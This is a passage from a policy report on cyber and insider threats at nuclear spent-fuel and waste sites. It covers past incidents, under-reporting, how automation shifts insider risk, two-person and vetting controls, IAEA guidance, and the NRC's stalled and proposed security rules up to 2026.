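| Unnamed nuclear plant, 2013 or 2014 | Not public | Some disruption, details not public | Moderate; the IAEA's head confirmed it but gave few details |
| Monju, 2014 | Office computer in the control room | None known | Strong for the infection, weaker for the data loss |
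| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | Company documents and staff data | None | Strong; the hackers published the documents |
| Gundremmingen, 2016 | Fuel-machine display computer and 18 removable drives | None; reactor already off the grid | Strong for the infection, weak for the reported shutdown |
| Chernobyl, 2017 | Automated radiation monitoring | None; staff measured by hand | Strong |
| Sellafield offences, 2019–2023 | Checks of IT and OT, protection of sensitive information | None known | Very strong for the offences; no evidence of an intrusion |
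| Sellafield hacking allegations, from 2015 | IT networks | None established | Weak; mostly unnamed sources, and the company denies them |
| British power plant, 2026 | Not public | Four-day stoppage | Fairly strong for the stoppage, weaker for the link to Iran |

None of these incidents is known to have released radioactive material. Only Natanz involved proven damage to nuclear equipment, and that plant was not handling spent fuel or waste. Chernobyl and Sellafield are the only back-end sites in the table, too few to calculate how often such incidents happen.

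### What secrecy does to the record

The public record is incomplete. In October 2016 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that an unnamed nuclear power plant had suffered a "disruptive" cyber attack two to three years earlier. The public might never have known about the attack if he had not mentioned it.

Amano's remark also led to guesses about which plant he meant. *Shocking, a German nuclear plant suffered a disruptive cyber attack* (Paganini, 2016) placed it in Germany. If that was a mistake, it may be because Amano was visiting Germany when he spoke. Security Affairs said he probably meant Gundremmingen, but the dates do not fit, because RWE had found the malware there only six months before his remark.

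Operators sometimes deny an incident before they have established the facts. In October 2019, officials at India's Kudankulam nuclear plant dismissed reports of a cyber attack. A day later, the plant's owner confirmed that there had been malware on a computer in the administrative network, but said that the plant's own systems were unaffected. The denial may have been an honest mistake about which network people were discussing, but it made later reassurances harder to trust.

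Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how an attack worked could help someone repeat it, especially if other sites use the same equipment and have not yet fixed the weakness. That is a good reason to withhold technical details for a while, but a weaker reason to hide that an incident occurred, how long it stopped work or whether it affected nuclear material, since an attacker would learn little from those facts.

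Countries also differ in what they reveal. Sellafield's failings are public because Britain's regulator prosecuted the company. An operator with similar problems elsewhere might receive a confidential letter, and its country would appear to have a better record. A long list of incidents can therefore reflect open regulation as much as poor security.

Incomplete disclosure also makes trends unreliable. Suppose that 20 incidents happen in each of two decades. If operators disclose 10 percent of them in the first decade and 50 percent in the second, the number on the public record will rise from two to ten, even though the actual number has not changed.

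Under-reporting also affects some types of harm more than others. Stoppages are hard to hide if customers or contractors notice them. Data theft may stay secret unless the thieves publish the data, and the victim may not know it happened. Altered inventory records could be the least visible.

A large release of radioactivity would be much harder to conceal. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced in reactor fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Nothing suggests that a cyber attack caused the release. Outsiders can therefore detect a release that nobody admits to, even if they cannot establish its cause.

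The absence of any known release through computers is therefore fairly trustworthy for large releases, but it does not prove that the risk is tiny. Suppose that 200 sites had each operated for 25 years without such a release, giving 5,000 site-years of experience. If the chance of a release at each site were 600 in a million a year, the expected number over that time would be three. The probability of seeing none would still be about 5 percent:

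(1 − 0.0006)^5,000 = about 0.05

So a clean record of that length could rule out yearly risks much above 600 in a million, but not risks of 100 or 10 in a million. It would also come from a period when fewer machines depended on software and attackers had weaker tools.

Published accounts can also overstate an incident. Anyone who took those of Gundremmingen at face value might wrongly count it as a targeted attack that infected 18 fuel-handling systems and closed a reactor for two days. Operators could prevent much of this confusion by publishing a short factual account after each investigation, covering what was affected, for how long, and what they changed.

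## Does automation reduce the danger from insiders?

An insider is a person who misuses authorised access to cause harm, or whom others use to do so. Automation means fewer people work near the material at a waste or spent fuel site, so fewer could cause harm this way. But it also gives a few people, such as system administrators and robot programmers, control over many machines at once. Whether the danger falls overall depends mostly on how well the site controls what those few people can do.

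Nobody has published figures comparing insider incidents at automated and manual sites. The evidence consists of official guidance, a few cases, and reasoning about who has access to what.

### Malicious, coerced, deceived and careless insiders

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists access, authority and knowledge as the advantages that insiders have over outsiders. Just one of these may be enough to make someone a threat. For example, a manager at head office may never visit a store but still have the authority to order a delivery from it. The guide counts contractors, suppliers, emergency crews and visiting inspectors as possible insiders.

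The guide distinguishes people who knowingly help to cause harm from "unwitting" insiders, whom someone exploits without their knowledge. It lists coercion, such as blackmail, as a motive alongside money, ideology, revenge and ego, rather than as a separate type of insider. It has no category for careless people because it is about deliberate acts. It is still useful to separate willing, coerced, unwitting and careless insiders, since different measures work against each.

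| Insider | What happens | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Causes harm on purpose | Limits on what one person can do alone |
| Coerced | Causes harm because of a threat | A safe way to report the threat |
| Deceived | Does something that looks normal but helps an attacker | Training, and a second check on unusual requests |
| Careless | Breaks a rule or makes a mistake without meaning harm | Simple rules, and equipment that blocks common mistakes |

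The malware at Gundremmingen probably arrived on a USB stick, for example, and whoever brought it in was more likely careless than malicious.

The IAEA also considers how far a malicious insider would go. Some only pass on information, others take part, and a few are willing to use violence. The IAEA expects all but the violent ones to stop if they face a high chance of being identified. Good records may therefore prevent some harm as well as help investigators afterwards.

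### The unsolved sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone sabotaged the turbine of Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear power reactor, and the plant shut down automatically. Regulators soon concluded that a worker had probably acted deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The sabotage badly damaged the turbine, which is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but did not affect the reactor. The repair and lost output cost almost €140 million, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. The operator planned to restart the reactor on 21 December, four and a half months later.

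The investigation ended in 2022 without identifying anyone. BRF, citing the newspaper L'Echo, reports that there were too many possible suspects. At the time, the badge system did not match each worker's access closely enough to their job, and the area had too few cameras.

The Belgian regulator, FANC, ordered more cameras, a changed badge system and a "four eyes" rule at both of the country's nuclear power stations, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. It also took other measures that it did not make public.

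Accounts of the "four eyes" rule differ. In *État des lieux de la sécurité des centrales nucléaires belges* (Dierick 2015), a report to the Belgian parliament, FANC's head describes a double visual check of all operations. The Brussels Times describes a narrower rule, under which employees can enter certain areas only in pairs. The operator, Engie Electrabel, also mentions a ban on entering certain areas alone. The narrower rule is probably closer to daily practice, since a second check on every operation would take far more staff.

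Waste sites do not have turbines like this one, so the case is of little use for judging the damage an insider could do there. It does show why a site needs records that link each action to one person.

### How automation helps

Automation reduces the number of people who need access. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's waste-sorting example, the manual method needs 60 workers and the robotic method needs four. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each worker has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of deciding to cause harm. The expected number of such workers is:

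60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 a year with manual sorting

4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 a year with robots

That is a fifteenfold reduction, and the site can also afford to check four people more thoroughly than 60.

Machines' detailed records also make it easier to trace an insider. The IAEA recommends that sites record every entry or attempted entry to sensitive areas and computers. A badge record shows only that someone was in the room, but a robot's log can show which command the robot received, when, and from whose account.

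Interlocks enforce limits that people might ignore in a written procedure. The IAEA notes that backup equipment and automatic shutdowns may force an insider to defeat several separate systems, which takes longer and may fail. It also values standard procedures because they make unusual actions easier to notice. A robot that follows the same path every day sets an unusually precise routine to compare against.

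These benefits are greatest against someone who would have to touch the material or stand near it, as in most thefts.

### How it can move the danger elsewhere

The comparison between 60 workers and four assumes that each person could do the same harm. If each of the four controls 15 times as much waste, the expected harm is unchanged. The comparison also leaves out the robot's programmers, the network administrators and the supplier's engineers, some of whom may never enter the building.

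Locks and walls, which delay people on foot, may do little against someone who can already log in. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged computer access (permissions that ordinary users lack) might be able to compromise equipment in several places at once. It therefore recommends that computer protection rely less on delay and more on prevention, detection and response. It also says operators should not allow remote access to critical systems, such as those that matter for safety.

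Escorts have a similar weakness. An escort can see where a visiting technician goes and which cabinet they open, but probably cannot judge the commands the technician types. An escort for computer work needs to understand the system, and the site should record the session.

Benjamin and Hoff expect the shortage of cyber security experts to make the industry rely more on consultants and suppliers. They warn that this could create "an uncontrolled insider", because vetting third parties is already difficult.

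Automation leaves fewer colleagues present to notice that something is wrong. *Aftercare Guidelines* (De Laet, 2024), written for FANC, relies heavily on co-workers to spot changes such as isolation, money trouble or a new reluctance to follow rules. Four people who work together every day may know each other better than 60 do. But a programmer at a supplier's office may have no colleagues at the site, and the supplier's managers may not know which changes in behaviour to report to the site.

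Automation reduces the danger from operators more clearly than the danger from people who control the software. How much harm a programmer could do depends largely on whether the interlocks are wired separately or are part of a program that person can change.

### Vetting

Employers first check an applicant's identity, work history and qualifications. They then assess trustworthiness, using sources such as criminal records, references and, where the law allows, financial records. Because this screening is "only a snapshot", in De Laet's words, the Belgian guidelines recommend monitoring a person's reliability throughout their employment.

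Belgian and IAEA guidance both recommend closer checks on people who could do more damage. The IAEA, for example, recommends more frequent and thorough checks for network administrators and people who arrange remote access than for human resources staff. Seniority is a poor guide to how much damage someone could do at an automated site, because a junior programmer may be able to change more machines than the director can.

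A site must also end people's access when they leave their jobs. It knows when its own employees leave, but it may not know when a supplier's engineer resigns. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report departures immediately so that the site can close the engineer's account.

Vetting can easily become unfair or counterproductive. De Laet stresses that a change in behaviour does not prove bad intent, and that reporting it should also lead to help. Staff who expect punishment are less likely to report a colleague's problems or their own. Help is especially important for coerced insiders, who may be looking for a safe way to refuse.

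### The two-person rule

The traditional rule requires two people to be present whenever someone works with the most sensitive material. The IAEA says both must have a clear view of each other and the material, have enough training to recognise an unauthorised action, and be able to report it in time. Managers should change the pairs regularly, because people who know each other well may stop checking each other.

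A second person has to examine any program change before it is used and approve it from a separate account. Standing beside the programmer is not enough, since the harmful effect may appear only when the program runs. During live remote control, one person can watch the camera feed while the other checks a separate instrument, in case the picture is false.

The second check is useful only if the reviewer really makes it. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful changes. Two independent reviewers would both miss:

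0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

If the second reviewer simply trusts the first half the time, the figure becomes:

0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12 percent

That is three times as many missed changes, although the records would show two approvals in every case.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a store, one person might authorise the movement of a container while another carries it out. Different people should write, approve and install each software change. Each account should have only the permissions its owner needs, and sites can limit some permissions to the owner's working hours.

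Automation makes it harder to separate duties and rotate jobs because it shrinks the team. Four people cannot fill every role on every shift, particularly when one is ill. Where a site cannot take these measures, Benjamin and Hoff recommend recording and auditing what users do, especially on the most important systems. Someone at a different site could also approve changes, though that requires a secure connection.

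### Activity monitoring

Tools that learn the normal pattern of network traffic can also learn the normal pattern of people's behaviour. Benjamin and Hoff suggest looking for people who log in outside their shifts, use their badges in unusual places or install new software. Automated sites have more activity to record, so monitoring can be more detailed, but it has two important limits.

A log of robot commands shows which account was used, but not who was at the keyboard, so it is nearly useless as evidence if staff share passwords. An administrator may also be able to alter the log. The IAEA wants sites to protect records of who has opened sensitive information against modification, and the same protection makes sense for logs of robot commands. A site can send a copy of the log to a separate system that its administrators do not control.

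Monitoring is also weak against an insider who does only permitted things at normal times. Benjamin and Hoff call the British industry's existing insider programme, which includes vetting and the two-person rule, "effective", but give no figures to support this.

### Updating a robot's program: an invented example

A hypothetical plant uses a robot to put lids on waste boxes. A new type of box is three centimetres taller, so the robot's path has to change.

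1. The shift supervisor requests the change and writes down what should be different.
2. A programmer writes the new path on a computer with no connection to the robot.
3. A second programmer compares it with the old version and runs it in a simulation.
4. A safety engineer checks that the interlocks are unchanged and approves the file. The approval system calculates a short code from the file's contents, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
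5. An operator loads the file during a planned stop. The robot's controller accepts it only if the code matches.
6. The operator tests the new path slowly on an empty box, with a stop button within reach.
7. The system keeps the old version and sends a record of every step to a team that has no part in programming.

The second programmer expects to see only a three-centimetre difference, so any other change is a reason to stop and ask. The process works without anyone needing to know why the file is wrong. A malicious programmer would need help from others, and a coerced one could truthfully say that they cannot make the change alone. Someone who tricked the programmer into revealing a password would still need the other approvals. An honest mistake would probably show up in the simulation or the test on the empty box.

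The person who manages accounts on the approval system might be able to create false approvals, so that person should not write robot programs, and someone else should review any changes to the accounts. Staff will also be tempted to skip steps for small changes because the process is slow, taking perhaps a day for a three-centimetre change. A shorter procedure for urgent repairs is reasonable if it still requires a second person's approval.

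### Faked identities in recruitment

All these safeguards depend on the site knowing whom it has hired. Benjamin and Hoff warn that attackers could use deepfakes (convincing artificial images, video or audio) to get through vetting. An applicant might support a false career history with an invented online profile, then use a live deepfake to pass a video interview and join the company remotely.

Their warning, published in February 2025, was a forecast. They cited a case in which criminals had used a fake video conference to steal money, but no case of recruitment. They also thought attackers' tools were still fairly limited, but that is less reassuring after nearly two years of progress in AI.

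Similar deception had already happened outside the nuclear industry. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, said it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed suspicious activity on the new employee's laptop and said it had lost no data.

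A fake applicant would find it harder to get a job inside a nuclear site, where employers can meet people and compare their faces and fingerprints with official documents. The risk is greater at a supplier that hires programmers to work from home. Meeting new staff in person before giving them access is a cheap precaution, and sites can require it in their contracts with suppliers. A meeting would not expose a real person who has lied about their past, so employers still need to check with universities and former employers, using contact details they have found themselves.

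### Fitness for duty in the United States

American rules require nuclear power plants and certain other facilities to run "fitness-for-duty" programmes, partly to check that workers are trustworthy and reliable. These programmes include drug and alcohol tests and limits on fatigue. In June 2026 the NRC proposed changing them as part of a wider revision of its security rules.

The largest reduction is in random testing. The number of random tests plants carry out each year now equals 50 percent of their workforce. The NRC would lower this to 25 percent for most of a plant's own employees. Because some people are picked more than once, the chance that one of those employees is tested at least once in a year would fall from about 39 percent to 22 percent.

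The NRC bases the change on about 35 years of test results. The reduction would not apply to contractors, who test positive two to three times as often as employees. The higher rate would also continue for reactor operators, security staff, people who run the testing programme, and supervisors of important safety or security work. Network administrators and robot programmers are not on the list, so employees in those jobs could face fewer tests unless they also belong to one of the listed groups. The IAEA, however, advises checking administrators more closely.

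Other changes would make it harder to cheat on the tests. Between 25 and 30 percent of the violations found each year are attempts to cheat, usually by supplying urine from another source. The proposal would let plants use saliva tests in all cases, with someone watching the collection. It would also allow video assessments of workers who may be unfit, if a trained person is with the worker to notice signs such as the smell of alcohol.

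Two proposals would reduce routine work. Refresher training would take place every 24 months instead of every 12, and companies building reactors could escort construction workers instead of including them in a testing programme. Escorting suits someone who spends a few days on site pouring concrete, but it would be a poor substitute for vetting someone who installs control computers.

Automation can also make random tests easier to predict, because people in a very small workforce may be able to guess when the next one is due. Under the proposal, the NRC would require such sites to combine their workers with those of other companies in one testing pool. This requirement is intended for future reactors with few staff, but the same reasoning applies to a waste plant that four people can run.

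Drug and alcohol tests are only a small part of protection against insiders. They may reveal someone who is unreliable or open to blackmail, but a sober person with a grievance would pass.

### When people lose manual skills

Benjamin and Hoff expect workers to lose skills gradually as machines and AI take over repetitive tasks. Their main concern is recovery, because people will need those skills when the automation fails. At Chernobyl in 2017, staff could replace the automated radiation monitoring only because they still knew how to take readings by hand.

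The loss of expertise also weakens protection against insiders. Someone who has never packed a waste box may not recognise an odd movement by the robot that packs it, and the two-person rule fails if the second person cannot recognise an improper action. A site that has lost its own experts must also accept more of what its supplier tells it without being able to check it. New recruits cannot easily replace retiring experts, because universities rarely teach them about the oldest equipment.

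The white paper recommends identifying the skills people would need if automation failed, and training staff in them. Experienced workers should also write down what they know before they leave. At the imaginary plant, operators could spend one shift a month steering the lid robot by hand. This would slow production a little, but several people would then know what a normal lid placement looks like and could finish a box safely if they no longer trusted the program.

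## What do regulators require, and where are the gaps?

Many of the safeguards described so far, such as separately wired interlocks and second approvals for program changes, cost money and slow the work down. Operators are more likely to maintain them if a regulator requires them and checks. The IAEA's guidance covers every kind of nuclear site but is advisory. National rules are binding, but some were developed around power reactors, so a dry store or waste plant may have vaguer duties than a reactor.

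### The international scheme

The main treaty in this area is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Since 2016, an amendment has required the countries that accepted it to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. The amendment counts places that store or dispose of nuclear material as facilities, so it applies to much of the back end. Its principles include the graded approach, which means matching the strength of protection to the consequences of failure, but it does not mention computers.

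The IAEA gives the detail in a numbered series of guides. *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (42-G, 2021) mainly covers what a government should arrange, such as a responsible authority, legal requirements, and clear duties for operators and suppliers. The two technical guides on zones and security levels, 17-T for whole facilities and 33-T for control systems, help engineers meet those requirements.

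An operator following 17-T first identifies the site's functions, such as keeping fuel under water or tracking all the plutonium. The operator then finds the computers that perform each function or could interfere with it, and gives each computer a security level. The IAEA's worked example has five levels, with level 1 the strictest, but a country can use a different number.

Systems at the same level can be in different zones. For example, two cranes in different buildings could both be at level 1 but in separate zones, so that a problem in one would not easily spread to the other.

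The table places three generic systems in the five-level example. These placements are illustrative because the IAEA leaves the decision to each country and operator.

| System | What could happen if someone altered it | Likely level | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital safety controller that stops a crane carrying spent fuel | The crane loses a protection against an unsafe movement | 1 | Data can leave but not enter over a network, suppliers have no remote access, and two people make each change |
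| Database of nuclear material | Nobody notices that material is missing | 2 or 3 | Data enter only through a controlled boundary, and the database has no direct internet link |
| Office system for booking training courses | Staff miss a course | 5 | Ordinary office security, with controlled internet access |

The crane's security level depends on what it carries. If it moved only drums of lightly contaminated clothing, an error would do much less harm and a lower level might be enough. The database is harder to assign to a level because it cannot move anything.

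The guides also apply during decommissioning, when a system's security level may change. After the last fuel leaves a pool, the computers that control its cooling matter much less, and the operator can justify lighter protection. Dismantling then brings in contractors, new cutting machines and temporary networks, and some of these machines and networks may need stricter protection than the equipment they replace. Old computers remain sensitive even when unplugged, because their disks may hold drawings and passwords.

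This scheme suits waste sites well because it starts from consequences and does not assume there is a reactor. Its weakness is enforcement, because the IAEA can send experts to review a country's nuclear security only if that country invites them.

### American rules depend on the licence

In the United States, a site's computer security duties depend largely on its type of licence. According to the NRC's *Cyber-Security Rulemaking for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the agency sent security orders to plants that process uranium or make fuel after the attacks of September 2001. The orders contained one general cyber measure, which focused on emergency communications and came without guidance. In 2007 the NRC told operators to consider cyber attack as part of the design basis threat that they must be able to resist, but again gave no specific guidance.

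The first detailed rule, Section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, came in March 2009. It requires nuclear power plants to protect the computers and networks connected with safety, security and emergency preparedness. The rule covers a spent fuel pool at an operating plant if the pool's computers serve one of those purposes. It was not written for stand-alone dry stores or waste treatment plants.

In June 2012 the NRC's staff set out a roadmap for deciding whether other licensees needed cyber rules too. It listed four groups:

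- fuel cycle facilities
- reactors that do not generate power, such as research reactors
- independent spent fuel stores
- users of radioactive by-products, such as hospitals and industrial companies

Fuel cycle facilities are the only group for which the NRC staff drafted a separate cyber rule. In 2014 the staff concluded that these facilities needed one because the threat was growing, attackers had many ways in, a compromised device was hard to detect, and the consequences could be serious. The commissioners who head the NRC agreed in March 2015 and asked for a graded approach. The staff drafted a new section, 73.53, discussed it at public meetings, and sent a proposed rule to the commissioners in 2017.

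The rule seems to have stalled. The NRC's page on it, last updated in October 2024, still listed the next step as "Pending Commission Direction". The cyber changes that the NRC proposed in June 2026 concern only power plants, so they would not restart work on the rule.

Finishing section 73.53 would have done little for the back end of the fuel cycle. The draft covered plants licensed to hold enough nuclear material for a chain reaction, and plants that convert uranium to or from a gas. Most of these make fuel for reactors. The roadmap listed dry stores in a different group, and the NRC dealt with their security separately.

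### Seventeen years on a storage rule

An American dry store operates under either a general or a specific licence. A general licence comes automatically with permission to own or run a power reactor, so a utility can build a store beside its plant without a separate application. A specific licence requires its own detailed review. Both kinds of store can hold the same casks, but they have different security rules.

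Stores with a general licence follow the reactor security rule, section 73.55, and must protect their fuel against the design basis threat. Stores with a specific licence follow section 73.51, which does not mention that threat. Section 73.51 requires them to prevent a loss of control that could expose someone at the site's boundary to more than 0.05 sieverts, about what a person typically receives from natural sources in 20 years.

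The security rules for the two kinds of store differ less in practice than on paper. After 2001 the NRC sent security orders to the owners of both kinds. These orders gave all the stores a consistent protective strategy, according to the NRC's *Background on the Proposed Security Rulemaking for Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*. Stores with a general licence are also exempt from the hardest requirement of the reactor rule, stopping attackers by force. Guards at a dry store have to detect intruders, assess the threat and call the police. The NRC accepts this because the casks are massive and strong.

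In August 2007 the NRC's staff proposed new rules to bring the two systems together. They wanted to make the dose limit the test for every store. The limit would have the same value as the NRC's existing limit for accidents. An owner would have had to:

1. assume a particular kind of attack on a cask
2. estimate what fraction of the cask's contents would escape
3. multiply that fraction by the amount of radioactive material inside
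4. use a model of how a plume spreads to calculate the dose at the boundary
5. strengthen security if the dose was above 0.05 sieverts

The plan failed at the second step. The NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, to develop a method for estimating the escaped fraction. NRC specialists later reviewed the study and concluded that the method was not technically sound.

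The calculated dose is proportional to the escaped fraction, so if the fraction is wrong, the dose is wrong by the same factor. Suppose, hypothetically, that an owner calculates a dose of 0.01 sieverts, one-fifth of the limit. If the true fraction is ten times the estimate, the dose is 0.1 sieverts, twice the limit. Without a reliable estimate of the fraction, nobody can show whether a store meets the limit.

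The plan also had little support. At meetings in 2011, owners of storage sites and members of campaign groups both opposed the dose test, for different reasons, and preferred the design basis threat. In 2018 the commissioners reduced the project to writing the post-2001 orders into the regulations. The staff then recommended dropping even that, and the commissioners agreed in October 2023.

The NRC announced its decision not to adopt new security rules in *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Security Requirements* in May 2024, nearly 17 years after the first proposal. It argued that existing regulations and orders already gave adequate protection to every storage site, whatever its licence or location. It also said that owners understood the requirements and that it could handle new applications one at a time.

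In the same notice, the NRC rejected the last part of a 2008 petition from the C-10 Research and Education Foundation, a campaign group. The group had asked for all dry stores to be fortified against attack. The NRC answered that it had consistently found approved casks robust enough without added fortification.

### A disagreement inside the NRC

An NRC security staff member who had managed the Sandia contract disagreed with ending the project. The staff member's objections are in the NRC's *Alternate Views of Some Staff on Options for an Independent Spent Fuel*, which the commissioners received with the other options in 2022.

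The staff member wanted every store to protect its fuel against the design basis threat, and wanted the NRC to delete the 0.05-sievert test from section 73.51. The staff member called the existing test "unworkable", reasoning that if nobody could calculate the dose reliably for a new rule, nobody could do so for the old one.

The other objection was that the NRC had sent practically identical orders to one storage site after another, without the public consultation that issuing a regulation would require. Such orders are meant for urgent or unusual cases, but with no repository expected soon, these might stay in force for up to a century.

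The staff member described the existing protection of stores with a general licence as fully adequate, and did not claim that the stores were unsafe. The disagreement was mainly about whether the rules were consistent, public and possible to check. Shortcomings in these areas matter in a system that may have to last for generations, but they are weak evidence that anyone could cause a release from a cask today.

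Critics outside the NRC went further. Orange County Coast's *Beef up security at nuclear waste storage sites like San Onofre* reports the view of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, that the NRC had ignored the serious concerns that led it to consider new rules.

### Rules for a repository that does not exist

In February 2026 the NRC (2026) dropped three more rulemaking projects. The most important was a rule it had proposed in December 2007 for the repository then planned at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. It would have set new requirements for training, access, defence, reporting and emergency planning, and tightened the tracking of nuclear material. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) describes the rule as a response to the September 2001 attacks.

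The second project concerned fitness for duty at a repository. The third would have let licensees apply to use more powerful weapons at more kinds of spent fuel sites and for more kinds of shipments, but no additional licensees had shown interest. The NRC said it dropped all three partly because its priorities had changed. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and cut unnecessary burdens, and that work now came first. The NRC also cited the time that had passed since 2007 as a reason for dropping the repository security rule.

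Nothing changes in practice, because the United States has no repository for spent fuel from power reactors and is not building one. A rule written in 2007 would also need rewriting to deal with today's remote-controlled machinery. But whoever designs the next repository faces uncertainty. The staff member who dissented in 2022 noted that section 73.51 would apply to a repository as well as to storage facilities, and argued that settling the rules early would help the Department of Energy plan. Separating control networks and wiring interlocks independently adds little cost during design, but changing a finished plant is expensive.

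### What the June 2026 proposal would change for stores

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the difference between the two kinds of store by letting many stores with a general licence drop the design basis threat requirement. The dissenting staff member had wanted to extend that requirement to stores with a specific licence.

The option would let the owner of a store switch from section 73.55 to section 73.51 if the store had its own protected area (the guarded zone inside the security fence) away from an operating reactor. The owner of a closed plant could also switch once all its fuel was in dry storage. After switching, owners would no longer have to protect against the design basis threat. A store inside an operating reactor's protected area would stay under section 73.55, the reactor rule.

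| American site | Main security rule now | Under the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power plant, including its pool | 73.55 for physical security and 73.54 for computers | Same rules, with more freedom over how to meet them |
| Store inside an operating plant's protected area | 73.55, with exceptions | No switch to 73.51 |
| Separate store with a general licence | 73.55, with exceptions | Owner could choose 73.51 and leave the design basis threat |
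| Store with a specific licence | 73.51 | Same rule, with more time to report changes to its security plan |

The NRC cites the lower danger from a yard of casks and also argues that similar storage sites should have similar rules. Owners can already request exemptions from parts of the reactor rule, but each request takes work for both the owner and the NRC, and the change would make most requests unnecessary.

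The second change would give the owner of a store 12 months, instead of two, to report revisions to its security plan. The owner may make these revisions without asking the NRC first, provided they do not make the plan less effective. The NRC considers the longer deadline safe because of this condition. However, the owner is the first to judge whether a revision meets the condition, and a mistaken judgement could stand for a year before the NRC saw it.

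The switch would probably weaken physical security only modestly. The orders issued after 2001 would stay in force, the casks would be just as strong, and guards at these stores already rely on the police to stop an attack.

The effect on computer security is harder to judge. The design basis threat has included cyber attack since 2007, so a store no longer subject to that threat would not have to plan for cyber attack on that basis. The reactor rule also requires a cybersecurity plan. The NRC does not explain what, if anything, would replace either requirement at a store that switched.

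Even a serious cyber attack could not stop air from cooling the casks. But a strategy of detecting intruders and calling the police depends on cameras, alarms and communications, which increasingly run on computers. A short, simple cyber requirement for those systems would fit the graded approach better than either the full cyber programme used for reactors or no specific requirement.

The proposal also keeps the dose test in section 73.51, so more stores would come under a limit that an NRC specialist thought nobody could apply properly.

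### What it would change for computers

The proposal's cybersecurity section covers commercial power plants. It would affect spent fuel in pools at those plants but would add no requirements for separate stores or waste facilities.

The largest practical change is to the NRC's guidance on meeting section 73.54. The agency would remove about 19 percent of the recommended security measures to focus on safety and security rather than general good computing practice. It would also give plants credit for good methods they already use. It is hard to say whether the cuts are sensible without knowing which measures would go. A plant can waste a lot of effort protecting computers that could never affect the fuel, but general good practice prevents infections like the one at Gundremmingen.

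The NRC would also abolish its separate system for reporting cyber incidents. Plants would instead report them under the ordinary safety or security rules, depending on what each incident affected. No plant has ever used the separate system, so little would be lost in practice. But a cyber incident filed as a pump or alarm failure may be harder for anyone studying cyber attacks to find later.

Companies applying to build new reactors could choose between section 73.54 and a newer rule, 73.110, which sets stricter requirements where an attack could do more harm. This is close to the IAEA's approach. It would also make sense for waste sites, whose dangers vary even more than those of reactors, but the NRC has not proposed extending the rule to waste sites.

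The NRC would also change the rules for sensitive security information, such as details of how a site protects itself. Companies may now store and process it only on computers with no network connection. The change would let approved users view it from networked computers, as long as the files stayed on a protected central system. The NRC argues that the current limits are a burden, especially for companies that design security into new reactors, and that computer security has improved since it wrote the limits.

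Both points are fair, but the change would replace physical separation with separation that depends on software and settings. The NRC also bases its case partly on the design basis threat, which concerns non-state attackers. But the Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power case suggests that states may steal nuclear information too.

The NRC would also loosen the rules on suppliers' staff by requiring power plants to audit their contractors' access-control programmes every 24 months instead of every 12. Plants' own programmes would be audited every 36 months. The NRC would keep the contractor audits more frequent because plants see less of what contractors do. That reasoning is sound, but it is also a reason not to double the interval at a time when operators depend more on outside specialists.

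### Is the proposal final?

The rule is apparently not final. The public could comment until 27 July 2026, and the NRC had earlier planned to publish the final version on 23 November. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the president's order. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports new reactors, lists 12 January 2027, which appears to be the expected date of the final rule.

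If the NRC keeps to that date and to its proposed timetable, the rule will take effect in February 2027 and companies will have to comply by about mid-July. The details may change, since the NRC must consider the comments first.

### For and against the American changes

Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Nieh argued that the new ones would concentrate on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The total also covers drug testing, guard training and many other areas, so it does not show how much the storage changes alone would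 save.

McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports the flexible approach because it would let security fit advanced reactors without unnecessarily limiting the technology. The case for flexibility is strongest where designs differ a lot, as they do among waste facilities.

Lyman (2026) argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the proposal weakens security across the board. It would change the test for power plants from whether an attack could seriously damage the reactor core or spent fuel to whether it could release enough radioactivity to exceed a set dose. Lyman points out that attackers could then cause a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage.

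That follows from the definition, because the 1979 accident destroyed much of a reactor core but gave people nearby only small doses. The NRC replies that existing plants would meet the new test by continuing to prevent core damage. The new test is wider in one respect, since it covers a release from any source on the site. But a test based only on dose leaves out other harms an attack can do, such as wrecking a plant or stopping work for years.

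Lyman also objects to changes in how the NRC checks security. In some cases the agency has cut the resources for routine physical and cyber inspections by more than half. It also plans to stop running its own mock attacks on power plants by 2028 and instead observe exercises that the plants organise. According to Lyman, between five and ten percent of plants still fail the NRC's tests each year, so the tests are finding problems.

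The NRC does not hold mock attacks at dry stores, so they have little bearing there. The cuts to cyber inspections may matter more for the back end of the fuel cycle. A flexible rule lets each operator decide how to reach a result, so inspectors must judge whether the operator's solution works. That takes more skill and time than checking a list. Loosening the rules and cutting inspections at the same time therefore adds more risk than either change would alone.

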